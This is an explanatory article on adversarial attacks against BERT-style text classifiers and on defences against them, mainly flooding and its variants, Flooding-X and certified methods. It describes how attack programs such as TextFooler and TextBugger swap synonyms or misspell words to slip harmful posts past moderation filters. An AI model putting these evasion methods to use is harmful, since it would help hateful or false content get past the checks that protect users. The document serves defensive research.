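# Making text classifiers robust to changed words: flooding, R-Drop, random masking and certified ensembles

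## How text classifiers fail under changed words, and how robustness is measured

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, or harmful or harmless for a post. Neural networks often classify more than 90% of the texts in ordinary test sets correctly, but they do much worse when someone deliberately changes a few words. Researchers call an altered text an adversarial example if a person would give it the same label as before but the classifier gives it a different one. A classifier is robust to the extent that its labels stay the same under such changes.

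The problem matters in online moderation because people who post hate speech or false rumours want to get past the filter and can edit their posts until they do. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, cite a hateful sentence about immigrants that a classifier caught, but missed after two of its words were each shortened by a letter. They also ran four attack programs against an unprotected classifier on PHEME, a collection of 6,425 tweets that journalists had labelled as rumour or not. Between 43.6% and 75.0% of the altered tweets fooled the classifier, depending on the program.

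### From a text to class probabilities

The classifier in that test was BERT, a language model from Google, and most research on the problem uses BERT or a close relative. Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained it in two stages (*BERT*, 2018). In pre-training, the model learns from unlabelled text to predict a random 15% of the word pieces from the words on both sides. A mask symbol replaces most of the pieces it has to predict. In fine-tuning, a user continues the training on labelled examples of a particular task. The base version has 110 million parameters, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them.

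The fine-tuned classifier splits a text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, puts a special classification marker in front, and turns each piece into a vector. Twelve layers then update every vector in the light of all the others. The final vector at the marker, h, stands for the whole text. One added layer converts it into a score for each class, z = Wh + b, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

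p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small, fast classifiers, gives the same formula and notes that the calculation takes a single pass through the network.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss. For one example, this is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.105 when p_y is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5, and 2.303 when it is 0.1. The training loss is the average loss over the training set. The training error is a coarser measure, the share of training examples that the model gets wrong.

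Late in training, the loss can keep falling after the error has reached zero. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label of every training example a probability of 0.6. Its training error is zero, and its training loss is 0.51. Further training can raise every probability to 0.99 and lower the loss to 0.01, but this only makes the model more confident, since the error was already zero.

A model overfits when its fit to the training examples keeps improving while its performance on new texts stalls or gets worse. Dropout, a common remedy, sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero on each training pass, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one value. It also makes two passes over the same text give slightly different probabilities. Users normally switch dropout off after training.

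### One label, two ways to flip it

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) quote a sentence from a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Their program replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The review was still negative, but the classifier, an older recurrent network, changed its label from negative to positive.

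Misspellings can also change a classifier's prediction. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) took a negative review that Amazon's commercial sentiment service had labelled with 100% confidence. They put a zero in "Unfortunately", a look-alike character in "terrible" and a space inside "weak". The service then labelled the review positive with 89% confidence.

A classifier can cope well with random typing errors and still be easy for an adversary to fool. Typing errors fall on words without regard to the classifier, and most words hardly matter to the label. When Li and colleagues altered 10% of the words at random in their TextBugger experiments, at most 2.7% of the predictions of three older kinds of model flipped. Changes chosen with knowledge of the model flipped between 80% and 95%, usually with fewer words altered. Jin and colleagues ran a closer comparison on BERT. When they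 kept their search for damaging replacements but picked the words to replace at random, accuracy on news texts was still 80.8%. When they picked the same share of words by their influence on the prediction, accuracy fell to 12.5%.

Word substitution replaces whole words without changing their number or order. Character changes leave a word legible to a person, but the word no longer matches the classifier's vocabulary. A model with a fixed dictionary maps "fo0lish" to the same "unknown" vector as any other missing string, and BERT breaks it into fragments that carry little of the original meaning. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that a spell-checker can easily detect character changes. It is much less useful against a correctly spelt synonym.

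Inserting or deleting a word changes the length of the text and shifts every later word, which makes the amount of change harder to measure. For substitutions, the Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Insertions and deletions need the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

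### The standard attack programs

Most test results in this field come from three programs. Each estimates which words a prediction depends on most, then tries replacements for those words until the label changes or no acceptable replacements remain. All three can work from the classifier's outputs alone.

Attack programs differ in how they choose replacement words. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, uses near-synonyms and checks them for part of speech and for how similar the new sentence is to the original. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its candidates from a masked language model so that they fit the surrounding words. TextBugger uses both misspellings and near-synonyms. The programs are greedy, choosing one replacement at a time instead of working through the combinations. They also use the classifier's confidence to guide the search, so a model whose confidence barely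 changes can hinder the search without being more robust.

All of this assumes that the altered text keeps its true label, which it usually does. Human judges in the TextFooler study gave original and altered film-review sentences the same label in 92% of cases. But TextFooler also replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". Some of the failures that such programs record are therefore probably not failures of the classifier. This is a greater concern when the program changes more words. TextFooler replaced about 15% of the words in the film reviews that the judges saw. When attacking BERT, it replaced 22% of the words in news texts, which the judges did not see.

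### Three datasets of very different length

SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of single sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The sentences come from the same source as MR, an older set of review sentences that Jin and colleagues measured at 20 words on average. AG News contains short news items on four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology), with an average length of 43 words. IMDB contains whole film reviews, also labelled positive or negative, with an average length of 215 words. Counts vary slightly with how researchers split the text. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), for example, gives 44 words for AG News and 208 for IMDB.

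Much of what follows depends on text length. One changed word is about 5% of an SST-2 sentence and less than 0.5% of an IMDB review. A long review usually repeats its verdict in several places, so a defence can discard or alter part of the text and still have other evidence to use. A short sentence may depend on one adjective. But a long text also gives an attacker more places to make changes.

### Four measures

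Researchers generally report four numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that it still classifies correctly after an attack program has tried to change the prediction. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the program manages to change. Texts the model already gets wrong are excluded because there is no point in attacking them. Query count is the average number of times the program calls the model per text, and a higher count means the attack takes more work.

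In their 2021 benchmark of defences, Li and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy on AG News falls from 94.5% on clean text to 19.1% under the TextFooler attack. At those rates, BERT would classify 945 of 1,000 texts correctly before the attack and 191 after it. TextFooler would have flipped 754 of the 945, a success rate of 79.8%, close to the 79.6% reported in the benchmark. The average attack took 317 queries.

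The original studies of TextFooler and BERT-Attack give a still bleaker picture of the same model:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Program | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.2% | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| AG News | 94.2% | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

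TextFooler changed about nine words in the average news item and about thirteen in the average film review, although the review is five times as long.

TextFooler leaves BERT at 12.5% accuracy in one study and 19.1% in another, probably largely because the attacks followed different rules. The 2021 benchmark let attackers change at most 30% of the words in an AG News text and 10% in an IMDB review, allowed at most 50 synonyms per word, and capped queries at 50 times the number of words. Accuracy under attack depends on the model, the attack program and that program's settings, so figures from different papers are comparable only when all the settings match. The choice of test texts matters too. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) criticises the habit of attacking only a small sample and reports attacks on entire test sets. On the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2, TextFooler reduced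 BERT's accuracy from 91.54% to 6.59%, and TextBugger reduced it to 28.08%.

### A failed attack and a proof

All these numbers measure empirical robustness. A text survives TextFooler when the attack, with its settings and query budget, finds no change that works, but such a change may still exist. For an AG News text of 44 words, the benchmark's rules allow the attacker to replace 13 words, with up to 50 candidates for each. That makes more than 10^32 possible texts before any screening for similarity, and the query cap allows the attacker to try 2,200 of them.

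Certified robustness is a claim about the whole set. Write S(x) for the set of permitted alterations of a text x, for example every text that differs from x in at most three words. A certificate is a proof that the classifier f gives the same label throughout:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

If the proof holds, no attack that stays inside S(x) can succeed, whatever its method and however many queries it makes. The text's certified radius is the largest number of changes that the proof covers. A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if that label is wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test texts whose predicted label is correct and certified up to a given radius.

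The two main methods for producing such proofs for text are interval bound propagation and randomised smoothing. Interval bound propagation calculates the range of values that the permitted changes could produce at each layer, so it depends on the network's architecture. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It labels many randomly altered copies of the text and derives a guarantee from the vote. Because the vote is a sample, the guarantee normally holds with a stated high probability, not with certainty.

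A certificate also covers only what is in its set S(x). A proof about synonyms from a particular list gives no protection against a misspelling or a synonym not on the list. Li and colleagues made this objection in the 2021 benchmark, observing that every certified defence they reviewed except RanMASK assumed that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, which real attackers do not disclose.

### Adversarial training, the expensive baseline

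The most direct defence is to train on altered texts. In the simplest version, a developer runs an attack program on the training texts and adds the altered versions, with their original labels, to the training set. In the 2021 benchmark, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 19.1% to 38.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered texts. But the number of possible alterations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so the added examples cover only a tiny fraction of them.

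Another form of adversarial training works on the word vectors. Words are discrete, but their vectors are not, and a small shift δ in the vectors e can stand in for a changed word. Training then becomes a problem with two levels:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(e + δ), y) ]

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, L the loss, y the correct label and ε the largest shift allowed. The inner step searches for the shift that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss under that shift. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner step by taking several small moves in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the shift back whenever it exceeds ε. Each move requires another forward and backward pass through the network. FreeLB reduces the computation by also using the gradients from the intermediate moves to update the parameters,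 whereas PGD discards them.

Wang and Lin found that PGD multiplied training time on SST-2 by 6.3 and FreeLB by 2.6, measured on RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. The gains were small under TextFooler, where PGD raised BERT's accuracy from 6.59% to 8.73% and FreeLB raised it to 8.57%. They were larger under TextBugger, where PGD raised accuracy from 28.08% to 34.27% and FreeLB raised it to 31.80%. A common explanation for the limited gains is that a shifted vector may not correspond to any real word, so the model trains on inputs that no attacker can type.

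Adversarial training's poor results on SST-2 may be partly due to the settings used. In the 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues let FreeLB search over larger shifts. The resulting variant, FreeLB++, beat the best previous accuracy under TextFooler by 13.6 percentage points on AG News, without any list of synonyms and with slightly better clean accuracy than before.

Chai and colleagues argue that training on adversarial texts protects a classifier mainly against the attacks that produced those texts, and less against attacks the developer did not foresee. On their rumour tweets, this training helped against all four attack programs, but the most successful one still fooled the retrained model 63.4% of the time, down from 75.0% before retraining.

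## Flooding: holding the training loss above zero

Flooding uses no damaging inputs, so it avoids the search for them that takes up much of the computation in adversarial training. It leaves the training texts and their vectors unchanged and alters one line of the training program, so that the training loss settles at a small positive value instead of falling towards zero. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) proposed flooding as a remedy for overfitting and tested it on artificial data and images. The experiments measured generalisation, meaning accuracy on new but unaltered examples, and did not include attacks on the models.

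### Reversing the step below a chosen level

Ishida and colleagues argue that lowering the training loss further once the training error is zero makes a model overconfident and can make it worse on new data. They replace the training loss J with

J̃ = |J − b| + b

where b, the flood level, is a small positive number that the developer chooses. When J is above b, J̃ equals J and training runs as usual. When J is below b, J̃ equals 2b − J, which goes up as J goes down. Lowering J̃ then means raising J, so gradient descent on the original loss turns into gradient ascent. The loss falls to about b and hovers there.

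In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, the change is a single line after the program has computed the loss:

`flood = (loss - b).abs() + b`

The program then takes its gradients from `flood` instead of `loss`. Unlike PGD, this adds no pass through the network.

With a flood level of b = 0.10, a loss of 0.30 stays at |0.30 − 0.10| + 0.10 = 0.30. A loss of 0.04 becomes |0.04 − 0.10| + 0.10 = 0.16 and its gradient changes sign, so the next step makes the model slightly worse on those examples. If every example had a loss of 0.10, the model would give each correct label a probability of about 0.905, and its training error would still be zero. In the image experiments, the flood level that worked best on validation data (examples set aside for choosing settings) often left every training example correctly classified.

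Training programs rarely compute the loss on the whole training set at once. They work through it in small batches and apply the flooding formula to each batch. Suppose two batches have losses of 0.04 and 0.16. Their average is exactly 0.10, so flooding on the full set would leave the model where it is. Batch by batch, though, the program pushes the first loss up and the second one down. The flooded losses are 0.16 and 0.16, which average 0.16, while the flooded loss of the full set is 0.10. The same inequality holds for any M batches of equal size with losses J_1 to J_M and average J:

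|J − b| + b ≤ (1/M) Σ_m ( |J_m − b| + b )

The absolute value of an average never exceeds the average of the absolute values, so training in batches minimises an upper bound on the objective that Ishida and colleagues defined.

### Gains on artificial data and images

For their first experiments, Ishida and colleagues generated three two-class datasets: two overlapping clouds of points, a pair of interlocking spirals, and points on either side of a wavy boundary. They flipped 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels at random. The training sets had only 100 examples (100 per class for the spirals) and the network had five hidden layers of 500 units, so it could easily memorise the flipped labels. They trained it for 500 epochs, or passes through the data, and chose the flood level by accuracy on a validation set.

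They also compared flooding with early stopping, the standard remedy, which keeps the version of the model from whichever epoch had the best validation accuracy. These are the average test accuracies over ten trials with 10% of the labels flipped:

| Dataset | Last epoch, no flooding | Last epoch, flooding | Early stopping, no flooding | Early stopping, flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clouds | 78.44% | 83.59% | 81.09% | 83.87% |
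| Spirals | 82.38% | 87.64% | 84.48% | 88.01% |
| Wavy boundary | 78.47% | 85.78% | 83.88% | 85.10% |

Flooding gained 5.2 to 7.3 percentage points over training to the last epoch without it. Early stopping alone recovered much of that gain, and on the wavy boundary flooding added only 1.2 points beyond it. With 1% of the labels flipped, flooding's gain at the last epoch was 0.04 to 1.6 points. The best flood level also rose with the share of wrong labels, from an average of 0.03 to 0.24 on the spirals. This makes sense because a model that fits every label with near certainty has also learned the wrong ones.

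Ishida and colleagues object that the best epoch for early stopping depends on chance events in a particular run, such as the order of the batches, and may not be the best epoch in the next run. But flooding also requires choosing a setting, the flood level. They tried every level from 0 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01, and each level needs a separate training run. The 51 runs can go in parallel, but they take a lot of computation for a method that changes one line of code.

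The image experiments used handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters, house numbers, and small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. Across twelve combinations of dataset, network and other remedies for overfitting, flooding raised accuracy at the last epoch in nine and lowered it in two. In the twelfth, a flood level of zero, which is ordinary training, did best on the validation data. The counts were the same with early stopping. The largest gain was 1.56 points, from 88.05% to 89.61% on CIFAR-10, and many gains were below half a point. The results give one accuracy per combination and no measure of spread, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

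In ordinary training, the test loss falls at first and then climbs as the model overfits. In most of the flooded runs, it fell, rose, and then fell again, ending lower than it did without flooding. Ishida and colleagues call this a double descent curve. The improvement in test loss looks more impressive than the gains in accuracy, probably because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes so heavily. A model can lower its test loss a great deal by becoming less sure of its mistakes, without correcting any of them. For example, the loss on a wrong answer is 6.9 if the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.001, but only 2.3 if it gave it 0.1.

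### The flat-minimum explanation

In the usual explanation of why flooding helps, the loss is a landscape over the model's parameters. A minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters barely alter the loss, and sharp if the loss climbs steeply on all sides. The landscape for new data resembles the one for the training data but does not match it exactly. A small mismatch raises the loss much less in a flat region than in a sharp one, so models in flat regions should do better on new data. Ishida and colleagues expect a flooded model, which keeps moving at a roughly constant loss, to drift out of sharp regions and into flatter ones.

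To check, Ishida and colleagues shifted the parameters of trained networks along a line and plotted how the loss changed. They did this for a flooded model when its loss first dropped below the flood level, for the same model at the end of training, and for a model trained without flooding. During flooding, the test loss became lower and flatter. They showed this only in plots, without measuring flatness numerically, and they offer the flatter loss only as a possible reason for the better accuracy.

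Holland and Nakatani (2023), in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding*, make the connection more exact. Let w be the parameters and α the step size, and suppose the loss is just above b. One step of descent takes the parameters to w′ = w − α∇J(w). If the loss there is below b, the next step is an ascent, to w″ = w′ + α∇J(w′). Put together, for small α,

w″ = w − α[∇J(w) − ∇J(w′)] ≈ w − (α²/2) ∇‖∇J(w)‖²

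The two steps nearly cancel, leaving a small move that reduces the squared length of the gradient and so leads towards a region where the loss is less steep. Flooding gets this effect with one gradient calculation per step, while sharpness-aware minimisation, a related method designed to find flat regions, needs at least two.

Some evidence fits this account poorly. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *iFlood*, tracked the gradients during training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found them noticeably larger with flooding than without it. This does not refute the algebra, since flooding keeps the loss at a level where the gradient is not zero, while ordinary training lowers the loss towards its minimum, where gradients shrink towards zero. But the flooded model's parameters were evidently still changing considerably when training stopped. Holland and Nakatani also note that flatness often accompanies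 good generalisation but is not strictly necessary for it.

Ishida and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on flatness. The training loss usually underestimates a model's loss on new data (its true loss). If the true loss is 0.30, the training loss is 0.04 and b = 0.10, the flooded loss is 0.16, which is still too low but closer. They prove that for any fixed model whose true loss is at least b, the flooded loss estimates the true loss at least as well as the training loss does, measured by mean squared error. I would not rely much on this argument alone, because the proof assumes a model fixed in advance, whereas training chooses the model to fit the data, and a better estimate of the loss does not necessarily mean a better classifier.

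### One level for each example

Flooding controls only the average training loss, and very different models can have the same average. With b = 0.10, one model might have a loss of 0.10 on every training example, while another has zero loss on half of them and 0.20 on the rest. Flooding treats the two as equally good. Xie and colleagues found that repeated runs with flooding produced models that disagreed with each other more than models from ordinary training did. They also point out that the gap between the batch objective and the intended one widens as batches get smaller.

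Their alternative, iFlood (short for "individual flood"), applies the formula to the loss L_i of each example before averaging over the N examples:

L_iFlood = (1/N) Σ_i ( |L_i − b| + b )

The batch problem disappears because a sum over examples splits into sums over batches. Every example now also has the same target. A loss of b means a probability of exp(−b) for the correct label, so b = 0.03 sets the target probability at 0.97. Training raises the correct label's probability for examples below the target and lowers it for examples above.

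Xie and colleagues relate the flood level b to the share of wrong training labels. If a share α of the labels is wrong, a sensible model should give each label a probability of 1 − α, which corresponds to b = −log(1 − α), or 0.105 when 10% of labels are wrong. They also found iFlood less sensitive than flooding to a badly chosen level. As they raised b on CIFAR-10, training accuracy dropped sharply with flooding, but with iFlood it held steady until b passed 0.60. This is consistent with the formula, since a loss of 0.60 corresponds to a probability of exp(−0.60), or 0.55, and a label with a probability above one half is still the predicted label.

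Unlike the original study, this one included BERT. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned it on the nine tasks of GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and averaged five runs for each method. On SST-2, BERT scored 91.88% with ordinary training, 91.86% with flooding and 92.09% with iFlood. The test set had 872 sentences, so iFlood's advantage over ordinary training was about two sentences, less than the usual variation between runs. The gains were larger on QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT scored 90.40% there with ordinary training, 91.14% with flooding and 91.22% with iFlood. Over all nine tasks, which used unaltered text, the original form of flooding made little difference on balance. It did better than ordinary training on three tasks, worse on four and the same on two. iFlood did better on seven and the same on two.

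Holland and Nakatani's own variant, SoftAD, also works example by example but replaces the abrupt reversal with a gradual one. It multiplies each example's gradient by φ(L_i − b), where φ(x) = x/√(x² + 1). With b = 0.10, an example with a loss of 0.04 gets a weight of −0.06, and one with a loss of 3.0 gets 0.95. Under iFlood, the weights would be −1 and +1. Examples near the flood level therefore have little influence, and no single bad example can dominate. In their tests, SoftAD was about as accurate as flooding, with a much smaller gap between training and test loss.

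### Levels matched to difficulty

iFlood gives every example the same target, and some examples are harder than others. Bae, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *AdaFlood*, illustrate this with CIFAR-10, where one photograph of a horse looks to most models like a cow, and a picture of a rat carries the label "cat". It makes little sense to hold these at the same loss as an unmistakable photograph of a cat. A model can safely become almost certain about the clear case, but to reach that certainty about the mislabelled one, it has to memorise an error.

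AdaFlood estimates the difficulty of each example with an auxiliary network that has not trained on it. The developer splits the training set into parts, holds out one part, trains the auxiliary network on the rest, and records the probability p_i that it gives to the label of each held-out example. After repeating this for every part, the developer sets a flood level θ_i for each example:

θ_i = −log[ (1 − γ)p_i + γ ]

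The number γ, between 0 and 1, limits the auxiliary network's influence on the flood levels. With γ = 0.5, an easy example with p_i = 0.99 gets a flood level of 0.005, which is almost no flooding. A suspicious example with p_i = 0.01 gets 0.68. Without the correction, its level would be 4.6, and the main model would be trained to be confidently wrong about it. The main model then trains with these levels in place of the single b.

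Holding examples out is essential. Bae and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data with some wrong labels, and it reached a low loss on all of its training examples, including the mislabelled ones. When they trained it on a second dataset of the same kind instead, the mislabelled examples in the first were easy to distinguish by their loss. To save computation, they train one auxiliary network on all the data, reset its last layers, and retrain those layers with each part of the data held out in turn. On CIFAR-10, this matched the accuracy of using ten separate networks and took between a quarter and a third of the time.

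The gains on images were small but fairly consistent. On CIFAR-100, with a standard penalty on large parameters, accuracy was 61.49% without flooding, 60.96% with flooding, 61.63% with iFlood and 62.31% with AdaFlood. Plain flooding also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues reported higher image accuracies than Bae and colleagues, who suggest this is because the earlier study chose its settings on the test set. However, Xie and colleagues describe holding out a tenth of the training data for that purpose.

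For text, Bae and colleagues used SST-2 and gave between 10% and 50% of the training sentences the wrong label. Without flooding, accuracy was about 90% when 10% of the labels were wrong, 78% when 40% were wrong, and 50% when half were wrong. All the flooding methods beat this baseline overall. AdaFlood matched iFlood up to 30% wrong labels and did noticeably better beyond that. This is limited support for AdaFlood on text, because only its lead at 40% is meaningful. SST-2 has two classes, so once half of the labels are wrong, they carry no information about the sentences and no method can learn the task from them.

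AdaFlood had a clearer effect on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On CIFAR-100, Bae and colleagues measured an average gap between the two of 18.3 percentage points without flooding, 14.0 with flooding, 19.8 with iFlood and 5.5 with AdaFlood. iFlood did poorly because it discourages any probability above exp(−b), even on easy examples. These changes in confidence matter for attacks such as TextFooler, which use the model's confidence to guide their search.

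Bae and colleagues acknowledge that AdaFlood tends to make the main model learn rare classes less thoroughly. Its auxiliary network sees few examples of these classes and tends to have a high loss on them, so AdaFlood sets their flood levels high. In moderation, the rare class is often the harmful one. Other researchers have used flooding for nearly the opposite purpose, to even out how quickly a model learns different classes.

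### Wrong labels are not altered inputs

These studies often call flooding and its variants robust, meaning that the methods tolerate wrong labels in the training data. The test examples are unaltered, whereas an attacker who swaps words leaves the training data alone and changes the text that the trained model has to classify.

The flat-minimum explanation does not show that flooding makes a classifier robust to changed words. Flatness means that the loss on a fixed input barely changes when the parameters change, whereas robustness requires a model with fixed parameters to keep its prediction when a word in the input changes. PGD and FreeLB train for this robustness directly. Flooding might provide some of it as a side effect, but the derivation above does not guarantee this. Testing it requires attacks on text, which the work on Flooding-X later carried out for BERT.

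Only Xie and colleagues tested altered inputs, and those were images. They trained networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on filtered versions that kept either the coarse shapes or the fine detail. iFlood tended to do better than flooding and ordinary training on the coarse versions and worse on the fine ones. They used the same filters for every model and did not choose them to make a particular prediction fail.

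## Flooding-X: flooding as a defence for BERT, and later tests of it

In *Flooding-X*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT with flooding and then attacked it with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, a test missing from earlier work on flooding. The flooded models kept far more of their correct predictions than ordinary ones did, although they had never trained on altered texts or shifted word vectors. They also did better than adversarially trained models in most comparisons, and each epoch took about a fifth as long as with PGD. Liu and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why flooding should have this effect, and a rule for choosing the flood level. Flooding-X is ordinary flooding with the level set by that rule. Three other groups have since tested flooding against attacks on text, with mixed results.

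### One step down, one step up

The argument concerns the stage of training when the loss hovers around the flood level and the program alternates between lowering it and raising it. Let g(θ) be the gradient of the training loss J at the parameters θ, and let ε be the learning rate. The program descends from θ₀ to θ₁ and then ascends to θ₂. As in the derivation by Holland and Nakatani, the two steps nearly cancel, and what is left depends on how much the gradient changes between θ₀ and θ₁. To a first approximation, that change is −εHg(θ₀), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the loss curves. The net move is then −ε²Hg(θ₀), and since the gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg,

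θ₂ ≈ θ₀ − (ε²/2) ∇‖g(θ₀)‖²

The two steps together therefore amount to one step of gradient descent on the squared length of the gradient, rather than on the loss, with a learning rate of ε²/2.

The formula can be checked on J = θ²/2, whose gradient is θ. From θ = 1 with ε = 0.1, the descent step gives 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, and the ascent step then gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. In the formula, ‖g‖² = θ² has gradient 2 at θ = 1, and ε²/2 = 0.005, so θ₂ = 1 − 0.005 × 2 = 0.99. The two results match exactly because the loss is quadratic.

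In the same example with a flood level of 0.45, the steps alternate only at first. The loss is above the flood level at θ = 1 (0.5) and below it at θ = 0.9 (0.405), so each descent is followed by an ascent, and each pair lowers θ by 1%. After six pairs, θ is 0.941 and the loss is 0.443, which is below the flood level. The next step is therefore a second ascent in a row, and it raises θ to 1.036, above its starting value of 1. This is unavoidable with a single parameter, because holding the loss at 0.45 also fixes the slope. BERT has far more parameters and many settings with the same loss but different slopes, so flooding could in principle move the model towards the flatter ones.

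A further difficulty is that Liu and colleagues describe a descent on one batch and an ascent on the next, but use the same function g for both. Two batches A and B have different gradients, so the two steps leave a move of −ε[g_A(θ₀) − g_B(θ₁)]. Most of that move comes from the difference between the batches, which contributes in proportion to ε. The flattening effect is proportional to ε², so the batch difference can easily outweigh it. The difference also may not average out over many batches, because the program descends on batches with high losses and ascends on batches with low ones.

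The flattening effect is also tiny at the learning rates people use for BERT. Wang and Lin, for example, chose between 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005. At 0.00002, ε²/2 is 0.0000000002, which is 1/100,000 of the ordinary learning rate. Strong curvature can partly offset this, since the actual move is ε²Hg, but the curvature in that direction would have to be 500 for the move to reach even 1% of an ordinary step. Liu and colleagues do not report the curvature of their models.

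Most developers train BERT with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients and rescales the move for each parameter. With the standard setting, the newest gradient makes up a tenth of the average. If the gradient has been g for a long time and flooding then reverses it, the first reversed gradient lowers the average only to 0.8g, so the parameters keep moving in the direction that reduces the loss.

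None of this rules out a flattening effect. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) independently derives the link and reports an experiment in which flooding shrank the gradient by an amount that depended on the learning rate, as the formula predicts. Experiments would be needed to show whether this effect matters for BERT trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.00002.

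### Flat in the parameters, steep in the words

Even if flooding leads BERT to a region where the loss is flat in the parameters, the loss may not be flat in the input, which is what an attacker changes. Liu and colleagues rely on earlier studies that associate the two kinds of flatness.

Flatness in a model's parameters is partly connected to robustness to changed words. A network usually starts by multiplying a word vector x by a matrix of weights W. If δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product Wx, then the slope with respect to the weights is δxᵀ and the slope with respect to the word vector is Wᵀδ. A method that shrinks δ therefore reduces both. But the second slope also depends on the size of the weights, so a model can be fairly flat in its parameters and still sensitive to a changed word. For example, with a single weight of 20, an input of 1 and δ = 0.1, the loss has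 a slope of 0.1 in the weight and 2 in the input.

Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the word vectors of SST-2 sentences and plotted the change in loss for models from several training methods. The loss changed less for the Flooding-X model than for any of the others, including those with adversarial training. This direct test of changes to the input is better evidence than the derivation, but it is a mild test, since random changes to a text flip far fewer predictions than changes chosen to cause errors.

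### Gradient accordance

Liu and colleagues found that a slight change in the flood level could greatly alter BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler attacks. Finding a good level also takes longer when robustness is the goal, because the developer has to attack every trained model. To shorten the search, they assume that the best flood level is close to the training loss just before the model starts to overfit, and try to detect that moment from the gradients.

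If two training examples have gradients g₁ and g₂, a small gradient step on the first with learning rate ε changes the loss on the second by about −ε g₁·g₂. Liu and colleagues call the product g₁·g₂ the gradient accordance of the two examples. When it is positive, learning from one example helps with the other. For example, if g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (1, 2), the product is 5, and a step with ε = 0.01 lowers the second loss by about 0.05. If g₂ is (−2, 1) instead, the product is −5 and the same step raises the second loss by about 0.05.

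Comparing every pair of examples would take far too long, so they work with batches:

1. Split each batch by class, and compute one gradient for each class in the batch.
2. For two batches, take the cosine between the gradient for one class in the first batch and the gradient for a different class in the second. The cosine is the product of the two gradients divided by their lengths, so it lies between −1 and 1.
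3. Average the cosines over all pairs of different classes. This is the score for the two batches.
4. Combine the scores of all pairs of batches in an epoch, or in a shorter stretch of training, into a single number.

The developer watches for the stretch in which this number changes sign and takes the training losses during that stretch as candidate flood levels.

Liu and colleagues contradict themselves about which sign of the score marks overfitting. When they define the rule, they treat a positive score as healthy, because an update then lowers the loss of most batches, and a negative score as evidence that the model has overfitted to some of them. When they discuss their training curves, they place overfitting above zero and report that the test loss starts to rise when the score turns from negative to positive. The caption to those curves mixes the two accounts, placing overfitting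 above zero but marking the stretches where the score falls from positive to negative.

The algebra of the output layer fits the second account, at least for two classes. This layer multiplies a text's final vector h by a weight matrix. Two texts with opposite labels push that matrix in opposite directions while their vectors h and h′ point roughly the same way, so the product of their gradients is negative. The product turns positive once training has driven the vectors apart. A change from negative to positive could therefore just mean that the model has learned to separate the classes. This covers only one layer of BERT, but it is a good reason for developers to check any sign change against the loss on validation data.

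The rule also gives a range of flood levels rather than a single one, and it works badly when the score changes slowly. Liu and colleagues blame this for a weaker result on QNLI, the task of classifying whether a sentence answers a question.

### Results on five datasets

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, AG News, IMDB, QNLI and MRPC, a set of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether both sentences mean the same. They trained every model for ten epochs and attacked the version from the last one. For SST-2 and MRPC they attacked the whole test set, and for the others a random sample of 800 texts. The adversarial training methods took five steps to find each damaging shift. For plain flooding, they searched flood levels in steps of 0.01 and reported the best result. These are the accuracies under TextFooler:

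| Dataset | BERT | PGD | FreeLB | Flooding | Flooding-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 10.8% | 16.6% | 15.4% | 26.4% | 34.9% |
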